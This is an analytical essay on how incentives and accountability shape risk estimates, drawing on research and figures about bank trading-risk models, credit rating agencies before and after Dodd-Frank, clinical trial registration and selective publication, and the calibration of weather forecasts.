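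The largest American banks already calculate their capital needs with both a standard approach and one that relies more on their own models, and must meet the stricter result. This requirement does not seem to restrain their trading models. Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026), a law firm's summary of rules that the Federal Reserve and two other agencies proposed in March 2026, gives the agencies' total for market risk at the nine largest banks as $453 billion of risk-weighted assets under both calculations.

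The proposal would end the use of banks' own models for operational risk (losses from events such as fraud and system failures) and credit risk (the risk that borrowers will not repay). This would take the estimates away from the institutions that gain from low ones, much as Chile did when it gave two key budget estimates to outside experts.

Banks could still use their own models for trading risk, but they would need a supervisor's approval and would have to show that the model was robust for each trading desk, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2026). Otherwise, the standard formula would apply.

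National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* reports that models would also have to estimate expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. Two banks can both have a value-at-risk of $23 million even if one would lose about $27 million on its worst days and the other $200 million. Expected shortfall reflects that difference, but it still depends on data and assumptions that the bank chooses.

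A legal analysis published by Mondaq notes that the proposal does not include the international floor for market risk. The proposal does include a ceiling, Debevoise reports, so in certain circumstances the capital required by a bank's model could not exceed the amount from the standard formula. This would protect a bank if its model gave a high figure, but the public would lack the floor's protection against a low one. A bank would therefore have even more reason to prefer a model that gives low figures.

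Better Markets (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argued that the proposal would increase reliance on banks' models and weaken safeguards adopted after the crisis. ISDA (2026), which represents the derivatives industry, called the proposal a constructive step but wanted further changes because it considered parts of it out of line with economic risk. The agencies estimate that the proposal would raise risk-weighted assets for trading at the nine largest banks from $453 billion to $546 billion. Better Markets' objection can still be right, because a bank could use a favourable model to lower its own share of the higher total requirement.

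The rules were not yet final in early December 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected the central bank to vote on them by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). The March proposal did not set an effective date.

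## Credit ratings: who pays and who can be sued

A credit rating is an outside firm's grade for how likely a borrower is to fail to repay a debt. Unlike a bank estimating its own trading losses, a rating agency does not hold the risk it assesses. But the borrower, known as the issuer, usually chooses the agency and pays its fee. In 2010 the United States made rating agencies easier to sue. Ratings therefore provide evidence on two kinds of accountability: who pays for an estimate and who is liable when it is wrong.

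### What a rating claims

Ratings run from AAA, the safest, down to D, for a bond already in default. On the Standard & Poor's (S&P) scale, bonds rated BBB− or better are "investment grade" and those rated BB+ or worse are "speculative". A rating ranks a bond against others without stating a probability of default. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) points out that nobody knows the correct default probability for each grade, which makes calibration hard to test. Defaults are also rare. In the paper's sample of 26,625 rating announcements for American non-financial companies between 2006 and 2012, no bond defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating.

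A better rating lowers the interest an issuer has to pay, so an agency that depends on issuers' fees has reason to be generous, especially if the issuer can switch to another agency. Concern for its reputation limits this, because investors will stop trusting an agency whose highly rated bonds keep defaulting. But issuers may pay even for an uninformative rating, according to the theory tested in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings* (Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, 2023). Insurers' capital rules, for example, favour highly rated bonds, so a high rating is valuable even if it doesn't help investors judge the risk. Competition is also limited, as three agencies (S&P, Moody's and Fitch) take 91% of the industry's revenue in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).

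### When S&P began to charge issuers

Agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. Photocopiers made that harder, because investors could share a report without paying for it. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. For four years, issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P, and both agencies rated many of the same bonds.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher before S&P changed its fees. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the two no longer differed. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain this, since it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

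The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. It lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, such as those of lower credit quality.

This is good evidence that the change in fees raised ratings, but the higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate, since S&P may have been too strict before 1974. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argued that a contract with the issuer gives an agency access to information the public lacks. Bonsall found that issuer-paid agencies' ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, compared with those of investor-paid agencies, and that their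 more optimistic ratings predicted higher profits.

The two studies are compatible if being paid by issuers gave rating agencies better information and also made them somewhat more generous. Private information could explain why ratings rose for weaker companies, whose prospects are harder to judge from outside. It is less obvious why such information would matter most for the bonds with the highest fees.

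Charging investors would not guarantee accurate ratings either. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, a small agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Investors who want higher returns without having to hold more capital would welcome such upgrades. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, but that Fitch was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. Because these comparisons include only one investor-paid agency, it is hard to separate the effect of who pays from the quality of the firm.

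### Two teams using one model

The mass defaults of 2007 and 2008 involved a more complicated product, the collateralised debt obligation (CDO), which is a pool of debts divided into slices called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top tranche loses money only if a large share of the pool defaults. An agency could therefore rate the top tranche AAA even if the debts in the pool were much riskier.

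That rating depends heavily on whether the debts are likely to default together. Suppose a pool contains 100 equal loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and the top tranche loses money only if more than 30 default. If the loans are independent, defaults average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, so more than 30 will practically never occur. If the loans all default together or not at all, the top tranche has a 10% chance of a loss.

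*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) draws on data from one of the three large agencies, where two teams used the same model. The ratings team dealt with the investment banks and assigned each CDO its first rating. The surveillance team monitored the CDO afterwards and did not have to win business. The sample covered 355 CDOs issued between 2002 and 2007 for which the surveillance team had reported within 180 days of the first rating.

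The surveillance team's assumptions were more pessimistic than the ratings team's. It rated the underlying debts at least one notch (a step such as BBB to BBB−) lower in 37% of CDOs and at least one notch higher in only 10%. It also assumed more correlation between defaults. In the example of 100 loans, the ratings team's average assumption would give a standard deviation of 5.3 defaults, and the surveillance team's would give 5.7. Together, these differences raised the level of defaults that an AAA tranche had to withstand from 32.5% of the pool to about 34.1%.

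Even a difference that small could matter, because many tranches had little margin. In about 20% of CDOs, at least one AAA tranche would have failed the agency's own AAA test under the surveillance team's figures. The agency does not seem to have acted on these results.

Griffin and Tang concluded that the surveillance team was more accurate, because the agency later downgraded AAA tranches further where that team had raised the correlation most. An average-sized increase in the correlation raised the odds of a deeper downgrade by only about 9%, and changes in the ratings of the underlying debts did not predict downgrades.

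The surveillance team also worked later and could have seen newer information, but the gap appeared before the mortgage market collapsed in 2007. It also remained when Griffin and Tang looked only at CDOs whose pools were already complete or nearly complete. Greater skill on the surveillance team is an unlikely explanation, since the ratings analysts were thought to have better pay and more staff. The results suggest that a shared model does not prevent bias if the people who choose its inputs have to please clients.

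Agencies also gave their most optimistic ratings to the type of debt that earned them the most, according to a study summarised in the *Review of Finance*. In 2005 they earned 2.5 times as much from products such as CDOs as from corporate bonds.

### What Dodd-Frank changed

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the crisis, became law on 21 July 2010. It let issuers keep paying for ratings but increased what agencies could lose by rating too generously.

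Before the Act, agencies had persuaded courts that ratings were opinions, protected by the constitutional right to free speech. Investors had to show that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was accurate, and most suits never reached trial. Under the Act, investors need only show that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation or to verify the facts it relied on. The Act also made it easier for the SEC to penalise agencies, and allowed the SEC to suspend an agency's registration for a class of securities if the agency's ratings were inaccurate. These changes took effect immediately.

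Under the Securities Act of 1933, experts who consent to being named in a registration statement, the document issuers file before selling securities to the public, are liable for material errors in what they contribute. Dodd-Frank also abolished a rule that had exempted rating agencies from this liability, but the agencies avoided it by refusing consent.

Issuers of ordinary corporate bonds could leave ratings out of the document, but issuers of bonds backed by car loans or mortgages had to disclose them. According to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*, the agencies' refusal derailed a $1.08 billion sale of bonds backed by car loans planned by Ford's finance company. Within a day of the Act taking effect, SEC staff told Ford that they would not recommend action against issuers who omitted the ratings. This relief was meant to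 last six months, but the agencies were still refusing in November, and a second SEC letter, *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010), extended it "pending further notice".

The relief was still in place in January 2022, when ten organisations and individuals called on the SEC to end it (Americans for Financial Reform, 2022). The provision remained law but had almost no practical effect, because the liability applied only to agencies that agreed to it and the SEC was unwilling to let the market stop.

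### Lower ratings after the Act

Dimitrov and colleagues tested whether the provisions that did take effect improved corporate bond ratings. They compared 18,606 rating announcements from January 2006 until the Act became law with 8,019 from then until May 2012. They adjusted for differences in the companies' debt, profits, size and volatility. They counted a speculative rating as a false warning if the bond did not default within a year. They used the fall in bond and share prices around a downgrade to measure how much investors learned from it.

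They also separately analyzed the 25% of announcements from industries where Fitch had the smallest market share. Earlier research had found that Moody's and S&P protected their reputations more where Fitch competed less, presumably because they had more future profit to lose.

| Change after the Act | All industries | Industries where Fitch had the smallest share |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a speculative rating | 1.19 times as high | 2.27 times as high |
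| Odds of a false warning | 1.84 times as high | 8.2 times as high |
| Average fall in bond price after a downgrade | From 1.02% to 0.65% | From 1.49% to 0.40% |
| Average fall in share price after a downgrade | From 2.46% to 1.25% | Smaller by 2.98 percentage points |

Reactions to upgrades did not change significantly. Dimitrov and colleagues concluded that the Act had made agencies more cautious without making them more accurate.

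Without the adjustments, however, the share of ratings that were false warnings fell from 44.8% to 39.2%, and the average rating rose from about BB+ to BBB−, as companies recovered from the recession. False warnings increased only relative to what the model predicted for companies in such good health. Agencies may simply be slow to raise ratings after a recession. Dimitrov and colleagues also found lower ratings and more false warnings after the 2001 recession, but that time the change was not related to Fitch's market share, and share prices reacted to downgrades as they had before.

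The definition of a false warning is a bigger weakness. Very few speculative bonds default within a year, so nearly every speculative rating counts as a false warning, and the second row of the table largely repeats the first. Extending the period to two years did not change the results, but most speculative bonds also survive two years. No investment-grade bond in the sample defaulted within a year, before or after the Act, so the study could not detect a reduction in the error that Congress wanted to prevent.

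### When only one error is punished

Dimitrov and colleagues' explanation is that the penalties are one-sided. Investors may sue if a bond defaults soon after a good rating, but nobody is likely to sue if a poorly rated bond is repaid.

Suppose an agency thinks a bond has a probability *q* of defaulting. If the agency rates it investment grade and it defaults, the agency loses *L* in lawsuits and reputation. If the agency rates it speculative and it is repaid, the agency loses *K*, perhaps because the issuer takes its business elsewhere. The agency does better to give the good rating when *q* × *L* is less than (1 − *q*) × *K*, which means when

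*q* < *K* / (*K* + *L*)

If *K* is $1 million and *L* is $19 million, the agency gives an investment-grade rating to any bond with less than a 5% chance of default. If a new law raises *L* to $39 million, the limit falls to 2.5%. The agency then rates bonds between the two limits as speculative, although nothing about the bonds has changed. Investors also learn less from a speculative rating than before, because it now covers bonds with a 3% chance of default as well as those above 5%. That would explain why prices reacted less to downgrades.

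A stricter limit can be an improvement. If fees from issuers had kept *K* too high, the old limit was too generous and a larger *L* would help correct it. The agency may also respond by investigating more carefully, which would improve its estimate of *q*. The formula leaves out this benefit, and evidence is needed to determine whether it outweighs the extra caution. Canada's overly pessimistic budget forecasts, made while the government was trying not to miss a target, may have had a similar cause.

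### Later studies that found benefits

Jankowitsch and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion partly because they used a different baseline. Downgrades move prices more in a crisis, when investors are anxious for news about who might default, and more than half of the earlier study's period before the Act fell in the crisis. Jankowitsch and colleagues separated the calm years from the crisis in a sample of 1,180 downgrades between 2003 and 2014. They also used three measures to separate simple issuers from complex ones: whether the issuer was a financial firm, its number of lines of business and its number of locations. The ranges in the table cover the results for all three measures.

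| Average fall in bond price after a downgrade | January 2003 to November 2007 | December 2007 to July 2010 | After the Act, to May 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple issuers | 0.50–0.53% | 0.96–2.11% | 0.73–0.96% |
| Complex issuers | 0.46–0.52% | 1.43–2.33% | 0.10–0.31% |

For simple issuers, downgrades after the Act were more informative than in the calm years, but less informative than in the crisis. After adjustment for other differences, the improvement over the calm years was 0.71 to 1.11 percentage points larger for simple issuers than for complex ones, which showed no significant improvement. Jankowitsch and colleagues argue that the extra legal risk made it worth investigating simple companies properly, but not companies that cost much more to analyse. If so, liability improves risk estimates mainly when they are cheap to check.

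*The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability on Credit Rating Agencies' Reliance* (2022) reports that after the Act, agencies waited for more quarters of good financial results before upgrading a company. They were then less likely to reverse the upgrade, and the companies were less likely to default. The Act had little effect on downgrades. This fits the idea of one-sided penalties, because an upgrade is the decision that could get an agency sued. But here the threat of a lawsuit made decisions better as well as more cautious.

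*An empirical analysis of the effects of the Dodd–Frank Act on determinants* (Ahmed, Wang and Xu, 2024) found that ratings also predicted defaults better after the Act, at least partly because agencies relied more on companies' financial figures. That reliance may have a drawback, since *Do Rating Agencies Apply Standards Consistently?* found that agencies applied their standards more uniformly, but that ratings conveyed less information as they became more mechanical. An agency that can defend a rating by pointing to published accounts has less reason to use an analyst's judgment that would be hard to justify in court.

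Toscano compared S&P with Egan-Jones after the Act. S&P's ratings were lower, especially for the large issuers that could bring in the most revenue, and S&P was less likely to reverse them or make large changes (Mike Ilitch School of Business, *Francesca Toscano's article accepted for publication in corporate finance journal*). But stable ratings are not always accurate, because an agency can avoid reversals by reacting slowly.

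On balance, the Act seems to have made ratings stricter and, for companies that are easy to analyse, probably more accurate. None of these studies isolates the effect of liability, because the Act also introduced annual SEC reviews and required new disclosures. Nor do they show that the Act fixed the ratings of products like CDOs, where the worst failures had occurred. Dimitrov and colleagues excluded those products because the market had changed too much since the crisis for a fair comparison.

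### The proposal to assign agencies

In May 2010, the Senate had voted for Senator Al Franken's amendment, which would have stopped issuers of those products from choosing the agency for the first rating. A public body or a self-regulatory organisation would have chosen it instead. The Franken amendment was closer to Gujarat's random assignment of auditors than anything in the final Act. But agencies have less reason to be accurate if they receive work whatever their record. The assigning body would therefore have had to reward accuracy, which can take years to judge because defaults can take years to occur.

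Congress weakened the proposal before passing the Act. It told the SEC to study the idea first and then set up the Senate's system unless the SEC found an alternative that would better serve the public interest and protect investors (U.S. Code, 2010). The SEC sent its study to Congress in December 2012. According to the law firm Orrick, the study discussed assigning agencies, changing an existing SEC programme, or paying agencies in another way, and recommended a roundtable for supporters and critics to discuss these options. Dimitrov and colleagues reported that by April 2014, nearly four years after the Act, the SEC had not set up any assignment system.

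## Clinical trials: registration, drug regulators and journals

A clinical trial compares patients who receive a treatment with patients who receive something else, often a placebo. A company that tests its own drug gains from a favourable result, much as a bond issuer gains from a good rating. An inexpensive safeguard against this bias is for researchers to name the main outcome and the analysis before they see any data, so they can't pick the most flattering result afterwards. For decades the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug, required them to do this for the trials they reported to it, but medical journals didn't require it when they published the same trials.

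### Naming the outcome in advance

A trial of a heart drug might record deaths, strokes, blood pressure and many other outcomes. By the usual standard, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than a placebo on any one of them. If a trial measures *k* independent outcomes, the chance that at least one will favour the useless drug is

1 − 0.975^*k*

With 14 outcomes, the chance that at least one shows a benefit by luck alone is 30%. Researchers who choose the main outcome after seeing the data can present that one as the trial's result. Outcomes in a real trial tend to be correlated, which lowers the figure, but researchers can also choose among several ways of analysing each one, which raises it. Naming a single outcome and analysis in advance brings the chance back to 2.5%.

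A public register of planned trials also reveals which trials never had their results published. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named the problem of unpublished results the "file drawer problem" in 1979 (Sparks 2009, *Prying Open the File Drawer*). In his worst case, journals would contain only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance. The United States had no general public register of trials until 2000.

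### Two accounts of the same antidepressant trials

The FDA had a private registration system much earlier. A company must register with the agency every trial it intends to use in an application and submit a protocol that fixes how it will collect and analyse the data. It must later report the results using those methods and hand over the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyse.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles on the same trials. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four newer drugs.

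| | 12 drugs approved 1987–2004 | 4 drugs approved 2008–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Positive, according to the FDA | 38 | 15 |
| Negative or questionable, according to the FDA | 36 | 15 |
| – of which journals reported as not positive | 3 | 7 |
| – of which appeared as positive | 11 | 2 |
| – of which never appeared | 22 | 6 |
| Average effect size in FDA reviews | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

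For the older drugs, a doctor who read every article would have seen 48 successes in 51 trials, while the FDA counted 38 successes in 74 trials. Eleven articles presented a disappointing trial as positive, although its planned main result was not significant. Nine of them omitted that result, and two gave more prominence to a more favorable one.

The effect size is the difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation among patients. If scores on a depression scale have a standard deviation of 8 points, the older drugs improved them by about 2.5 points more than a placebo, but by 3.3 points according to the journals. The published trials alone had an average effect size of 0.37 by the FDA's figures. Leaving out unpublished trials therefore accounts for roughly 0.06 of the inflation, and the way the published articles presented their results accounts for the other 0.04.

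This evidence is unusually direct because the patients, data and protocol were the same in both accounts. The companies had a protocol for every trial and followed it when they reported to the FDA, much as the same audit firms in Gujarat reported more honestly at factories that did not choose or pay them. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing papers or journals had rejected them. They studied only drugs that the FDA approved, so the size of the bias may differ for drugs that failed.

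For the newer drugs, the inflation was half as large, and journals accurately reported nearly half of the disappointing trials, up from about one in ten. The remaining inflation disappears if the analysis includes only doses that the FDA clearly approved.

Several things changed between the two groups of drugs. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public register, opened in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and the registration rate rose by 73% over five months in 2005. Congress made registration compulsory for many trials in 2007. Antidepressant makers had also faced lawsuits and bad publicity, and Turner and colleagues accept that reporting might have improved substantially without the new rules.

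Their list of the 30 newer trials provides a rough test of registration. All 22 trials with a public register number were published. Eight of these were negative. Journals reported six of the eight faithfully, and the other two appeared only in a combined analysis that looked positive. Another seven negative trials had no register number, and six of those were never published. Five of the six tested the same drug, vilazodone, so the pattern may reflect that drug's history more than registration.

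### What the FDA had and journals lacked

A journal editor usually judged a trial from the authors' own article. The FDA had the earlier protocol, the raw data and a list of the company's other trials, so it could see when an outcome had changed or a trial was missing.

The FDA also had more power over companies than journals did, because a company can't sell a drug without FDA approval but may be quite happy if a journal refuses to publish an unfavourable trial. Journals therefore had real power over authors who wanted to publish, as the jump in registration in 2005 suggests, but very little over companies that preferred not to. The FDA also decides only after its own experts have checked the figures, much as Norway's parliament votes on a project's cost only after outside consultants have reviewed it.

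A regulator can check each trial carefully and still require too few. A useless drug would succeed by chance in a single trial about one time in 40, but in both of two trials only about one time in 1,600. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 new approvals were most often based on one study.

The public also does not automatically learn what the FDA learns. *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (FDA, 2026) cites a 2015 internal analysis which found that when companies announced that the agency had declined to approve a product, they left out 85% of its concerns about safety and effectiveness. The FDA can correct this by publishing its refusal letters, but in November it appeared to have paused doing so, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu,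 2026).

### Heart trials before and after 2000

Public registration may have had a large effect on trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency that adopted it early. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 of its large trials of drugs and dietary supplements. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 were registered before publication, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 onwards were registered before publication, and only two (8%) found such a benefit. One trial in each group found harm. A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0005).

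Registration could have caused the drop by stopping researchers from switching their main outcome after seeing the results. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If their researchers had been free to make that measure the main outcome, around half the later trials could have claimed success, not far below the earlier rate. Before 2000, seven of the 30 articles did not specify a main outcome.

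Kaplan and Irvin considered several rival explanations. Newer trials might have compared drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, but the share using placebos hardly changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after). Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more likely. Unpublished failures are also a poor explanation, since journals publish nearly all trials of this size.

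Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help. The NHLBI also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Registration and closer supervision by the funder therefore came in together, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. The NHLBI may also have chosen treatments that were less likely to work, because 8% is a low success rate even for very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found a significant benefit on the main outcome in 33 of 120 very large trials from across medicine, or about 28%.

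The timing of the trials also complicates the link between registration and the drop. Eighteen of the 25 later trials started before 2000, so their researchers could not have registered them on ClinicalTrials.gov beforehand. Registering midway can still prevent researchers from switching outcomes after they know the results, but it is a weaker safeguard than registering at the start. Kaplan and Irvin say that their study can't establish cause. The drop is consistent with a strong effect of registration, but the antidepressant comparison is better evidence that researchers pick results when they can.

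### Journals that did not enforce their own rules

Once trials were publicly registered, journals could compare a submitted article with the original plan. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, tested whether they did. Over six weeks in late 2015, the team checked all 67 trials published in five leading journals, including the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), *The Lancet* and *JAMA*. All five had endorsed guidelines requiring authors to report every planned outcome and disclose any change.

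Fifty-eight of the 67 trials broke the guidelines. Authors correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, without disclosing that these were new. The trials had planned about 14 outcomes each, so authors had many to choose from.

The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. NEJM and *JAMA* rejected all 31 they received, and NEJM replied that it used its own judgment about which outcomes to report. Checking a trial had taken one to seven hours, little work compared with running one.

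These figures measure rule-breaking, which does not necessarily bias a result. A trial could fail the check by adding one minor outcome, and Goldacre and colleagues did not test whether the changes made treatments look better. Despite its rejections, NEJM had published 27 of 28 main outcomes correctly. But an earlier review cited by Goldacre and colleagues found that outcome switches favoured significant results in about half of the trials where researchers could judge the effect.

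Under a newer arrangement called Registered Reports, a journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to publish before the study begins. The journal therefore has the original plan, as the FDA does, and the result can't influence its decision. More than 300 journals offered the format by late 2021, according to Turner and colleagues, but major medical journals had been slow to adopt it.

### A reporting law without fines

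American law goes further than the journals by requiring results as well as registration. For many trials of drugs and medical devices, the organisers must post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion, whether or not a journal publishes them. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial* (2026) gives the current maximum fine as $15,107 a day, or about $5.5 million for a year's delay.

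In practice the expected fine is close to zero. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov – Notices of Noncompliance* listed eight formal notices in July 2026, the earliest from April 2021, and no fines. The agency sent two more in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). By contrast, the FDA (2026) had sent reminders in March about more than 3,000 trials whose results seemed to be missing or incomplete. It estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely covered by the law had no results on the site.

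The law still seems to have some effect. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that 89.6% of due results from the universities' trials were missing from the site in 2020. Almost none of these trials were covered by the American law. The groups differ in other ways, and the British universities may have published elsewhere, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many organisers obey a legal duty even when nobody fines them. Missing results bias the record only if they are worse than the rest. The FDA asserts that companies suppress unfavourable results, but its 29.6% figure does not show how many of the missing trials failed.

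A formal notice from the FDA seems to work better than a reminder from a campaign group. UAEM, which campaigns for access to medicines, reports that the few notices the FDA had issued were highly successful in getting organisations to comply. When UAEM contacted 39 organisations that were behind on reporting, their compliance rose by an average of only 2.17% in about three months, according to its *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis*. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* describes how the FDA nevertheless refused UAEM's petition to impose fines, citing its discretion. GMJ News' *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules* (2026) reports that the European Medicines Agency has recently begun to enforce its own reporting rules.

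### Estimates of harm

Nearly all this evidence concerns overestimates of benefit. A risk estimate is closer to a trial's account of side effects, where the bias would be towards finding too little harm. Researchers have measured this bias much less.

In one well-known case, described in *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005), GlaxoSmithKline paid $2.5 million in 2004 to settle a lawsuit over suppressed results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. Critics also accused Merck and Pfizer of withholding evidence that painkillers such as Vioxx raised the risk of heart disease. Turner's group, looking more systematically, found that journal articles on the older antidepressants often reported serious side effects incompletely and inconsistently with the FDA's information. But there is no figure for harms comparable to the 0.31 and 0.41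 for benefits.

In a modest sign of improvement, all the later heart trials reported the total number of deaths, compared with about 80% of the earlier ones.

Naming the main outcome in advance also helps less with harms. Researchers can plan to count deaths, but they can't name a side effect that nobody expects, and most trials are too small to detect a rare one. If 220 patients take a drug that causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing even one case is 20%, so an honest report would probably contain none.

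The FDA can order further safety studies after approval, when many more patients take the drug, but by then the company is already selling it. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that many of these studies are late. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* describes July 2026 research that found companies had completed the required or promised studies for nearly nine in ten drugs that had them. Both can be true if companies usually finish the studies but miss the deadlines. Patients may then take a drug for years before anyone measures its rarer harms.

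## Weather forecasts and experiments on forecasters

Anyone can check tomorrow's rain forecast within a day, which isn't true of an estimate of a drug's rarer harms. No regulator has to approve the forecast before people see it, and people seldom sue forecasters over mistakes. If forecasts have still improved, better methods can reduce error without regulatory approval or the threat of lawsuits.

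### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score. Write *f* for the forecast chance of rain and *x* for what happened (1 for rain, 0 for none). The Brier score is the average of (*f* − *x*)² over many days, so a lower score is better. Like the mean squared error of a set of budgets, it splits into parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

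Uncertainty depends only on the weather. If it rains on a share *r* of days, uncertainty is *r* × (1 − *r*). Calibration error is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often it rained after that forecast. Resolution is the average squared gap between that frequency and *r*, so it is high when a forecaster separates wet days from dry ones.

Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. Forecaster A gives a 30% chance every day. Forecaster B separates the days into 60 drier ones, on which it rains six times, and 40 wetter ones, on which it rains 24 times. B correctly gives a 10% chance on the drier days and 60% on the wetter days. Forecaster C separates the days in the same way but overstates the chance of rain on the drier ones.

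| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0% |
| B | 10% on 60 days, 60% on 40 days | 0 | 0.060 | 0.150 | 29% |
| C | 20% on 60 days, 60% on 40 days | 0.006 | 0.060 | 0.156 | 26% |

Skill is the share of the uncertainty that the forecasts remove. A's forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. C forecasts twice the true chance of rain on most days and loses only three percentage points of skill by doing so.

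The Brier score penalizes errors about rare events even less. If an accident has a true chance of one in 1,000 and a forecaster estimates it at one in 10,000, the calibration error is less than 0.1% of the uncertainty. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent score and still understate a rare risk tenfold.

### Improvement over the decades

Meteorologists forecast by running computer models of the atmosphere that start from measurements by satellites, balloons and ground stations. For decades, faster computers and better measurements have made these models more accurate. Since 2025, the European forecasting centre ECMWF has also run an AI model trained on past weather.

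Rain forecasts by the US National Weather Service, a public body, show improvement at two and three days ahead but not at one. In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) measured the forecasts' skill from 2008 to 2010. Between October and March, the forecasts removed 47% of the uncertainty one day ahead, 41% two days ahead and 33% three days ahead. A much smaller study published in 1992 had found 57%, 38% and 30%.

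How much forecasts improved depends on which lead times the older study covered. Bickel and colleagues list its figures as one, two and three days ahead, which would mean that next-day forecasts became worse and longer ones slightly better. But *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) lists the same figures as same-day, one day and two days ahead. If that is right, next-day skill rose from 38% to 47%, and two-day forecasts became better than next-day forecasts used to be. The longer forecasts improved in either case.

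Mild accountability, as well as better models, influenced these forecasters. HPC, the branch of the US weather service that forecasts rainfall, has published yearly scores for its forecasts going back to 1961 and comparisons with computer models going back to 1993. Because HPC publishes its own errors, even weather forecasting doesn't show the effect of method alone.

### The Weather Channel's rain forecasts

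The Weather Channel is an American company that publishes forecasts on television and online. Bickel and Kim checked about 169,000 of its rain forecasts for 42 places, made between November 2004 and January 2006. When the company gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were reliable. On average, the same-day forecasts gave a 23% chance of rain, but it rained on 18% of days. This overstatement was about three times as large from April to September as in the colder months.

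The 20% forecasts made up more than a quarter of all same-day forecasts. Correcting them alone would have raised same-day skill from 36% to about 40%, by the Brier formula.

A commercial forecaster might gain from such an error, since viewers probably resent unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine. Bickel and Kim suggested a technical cause and did not mention this motive. The company's meteorologists set the probability indirectly. They changed the description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program adjusted the numbers to match. The program counted any chance up to 29% as dry, so it seems to have treated 5% and 20% as nearly the same.

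The Weather Channel also deliberately avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain because it believed people would take this as an admission of ignorance, Bickel and colleagues report. It rained on about 22% of days, so a 50% forecast would have been a strong warning. The company's longer-range forecasts clustered at 0% and 60% instead. When it forecast nine days ahead, rain followed between 12% and 32% of the time whatever the forecast, so the 60% forecasts were too high.

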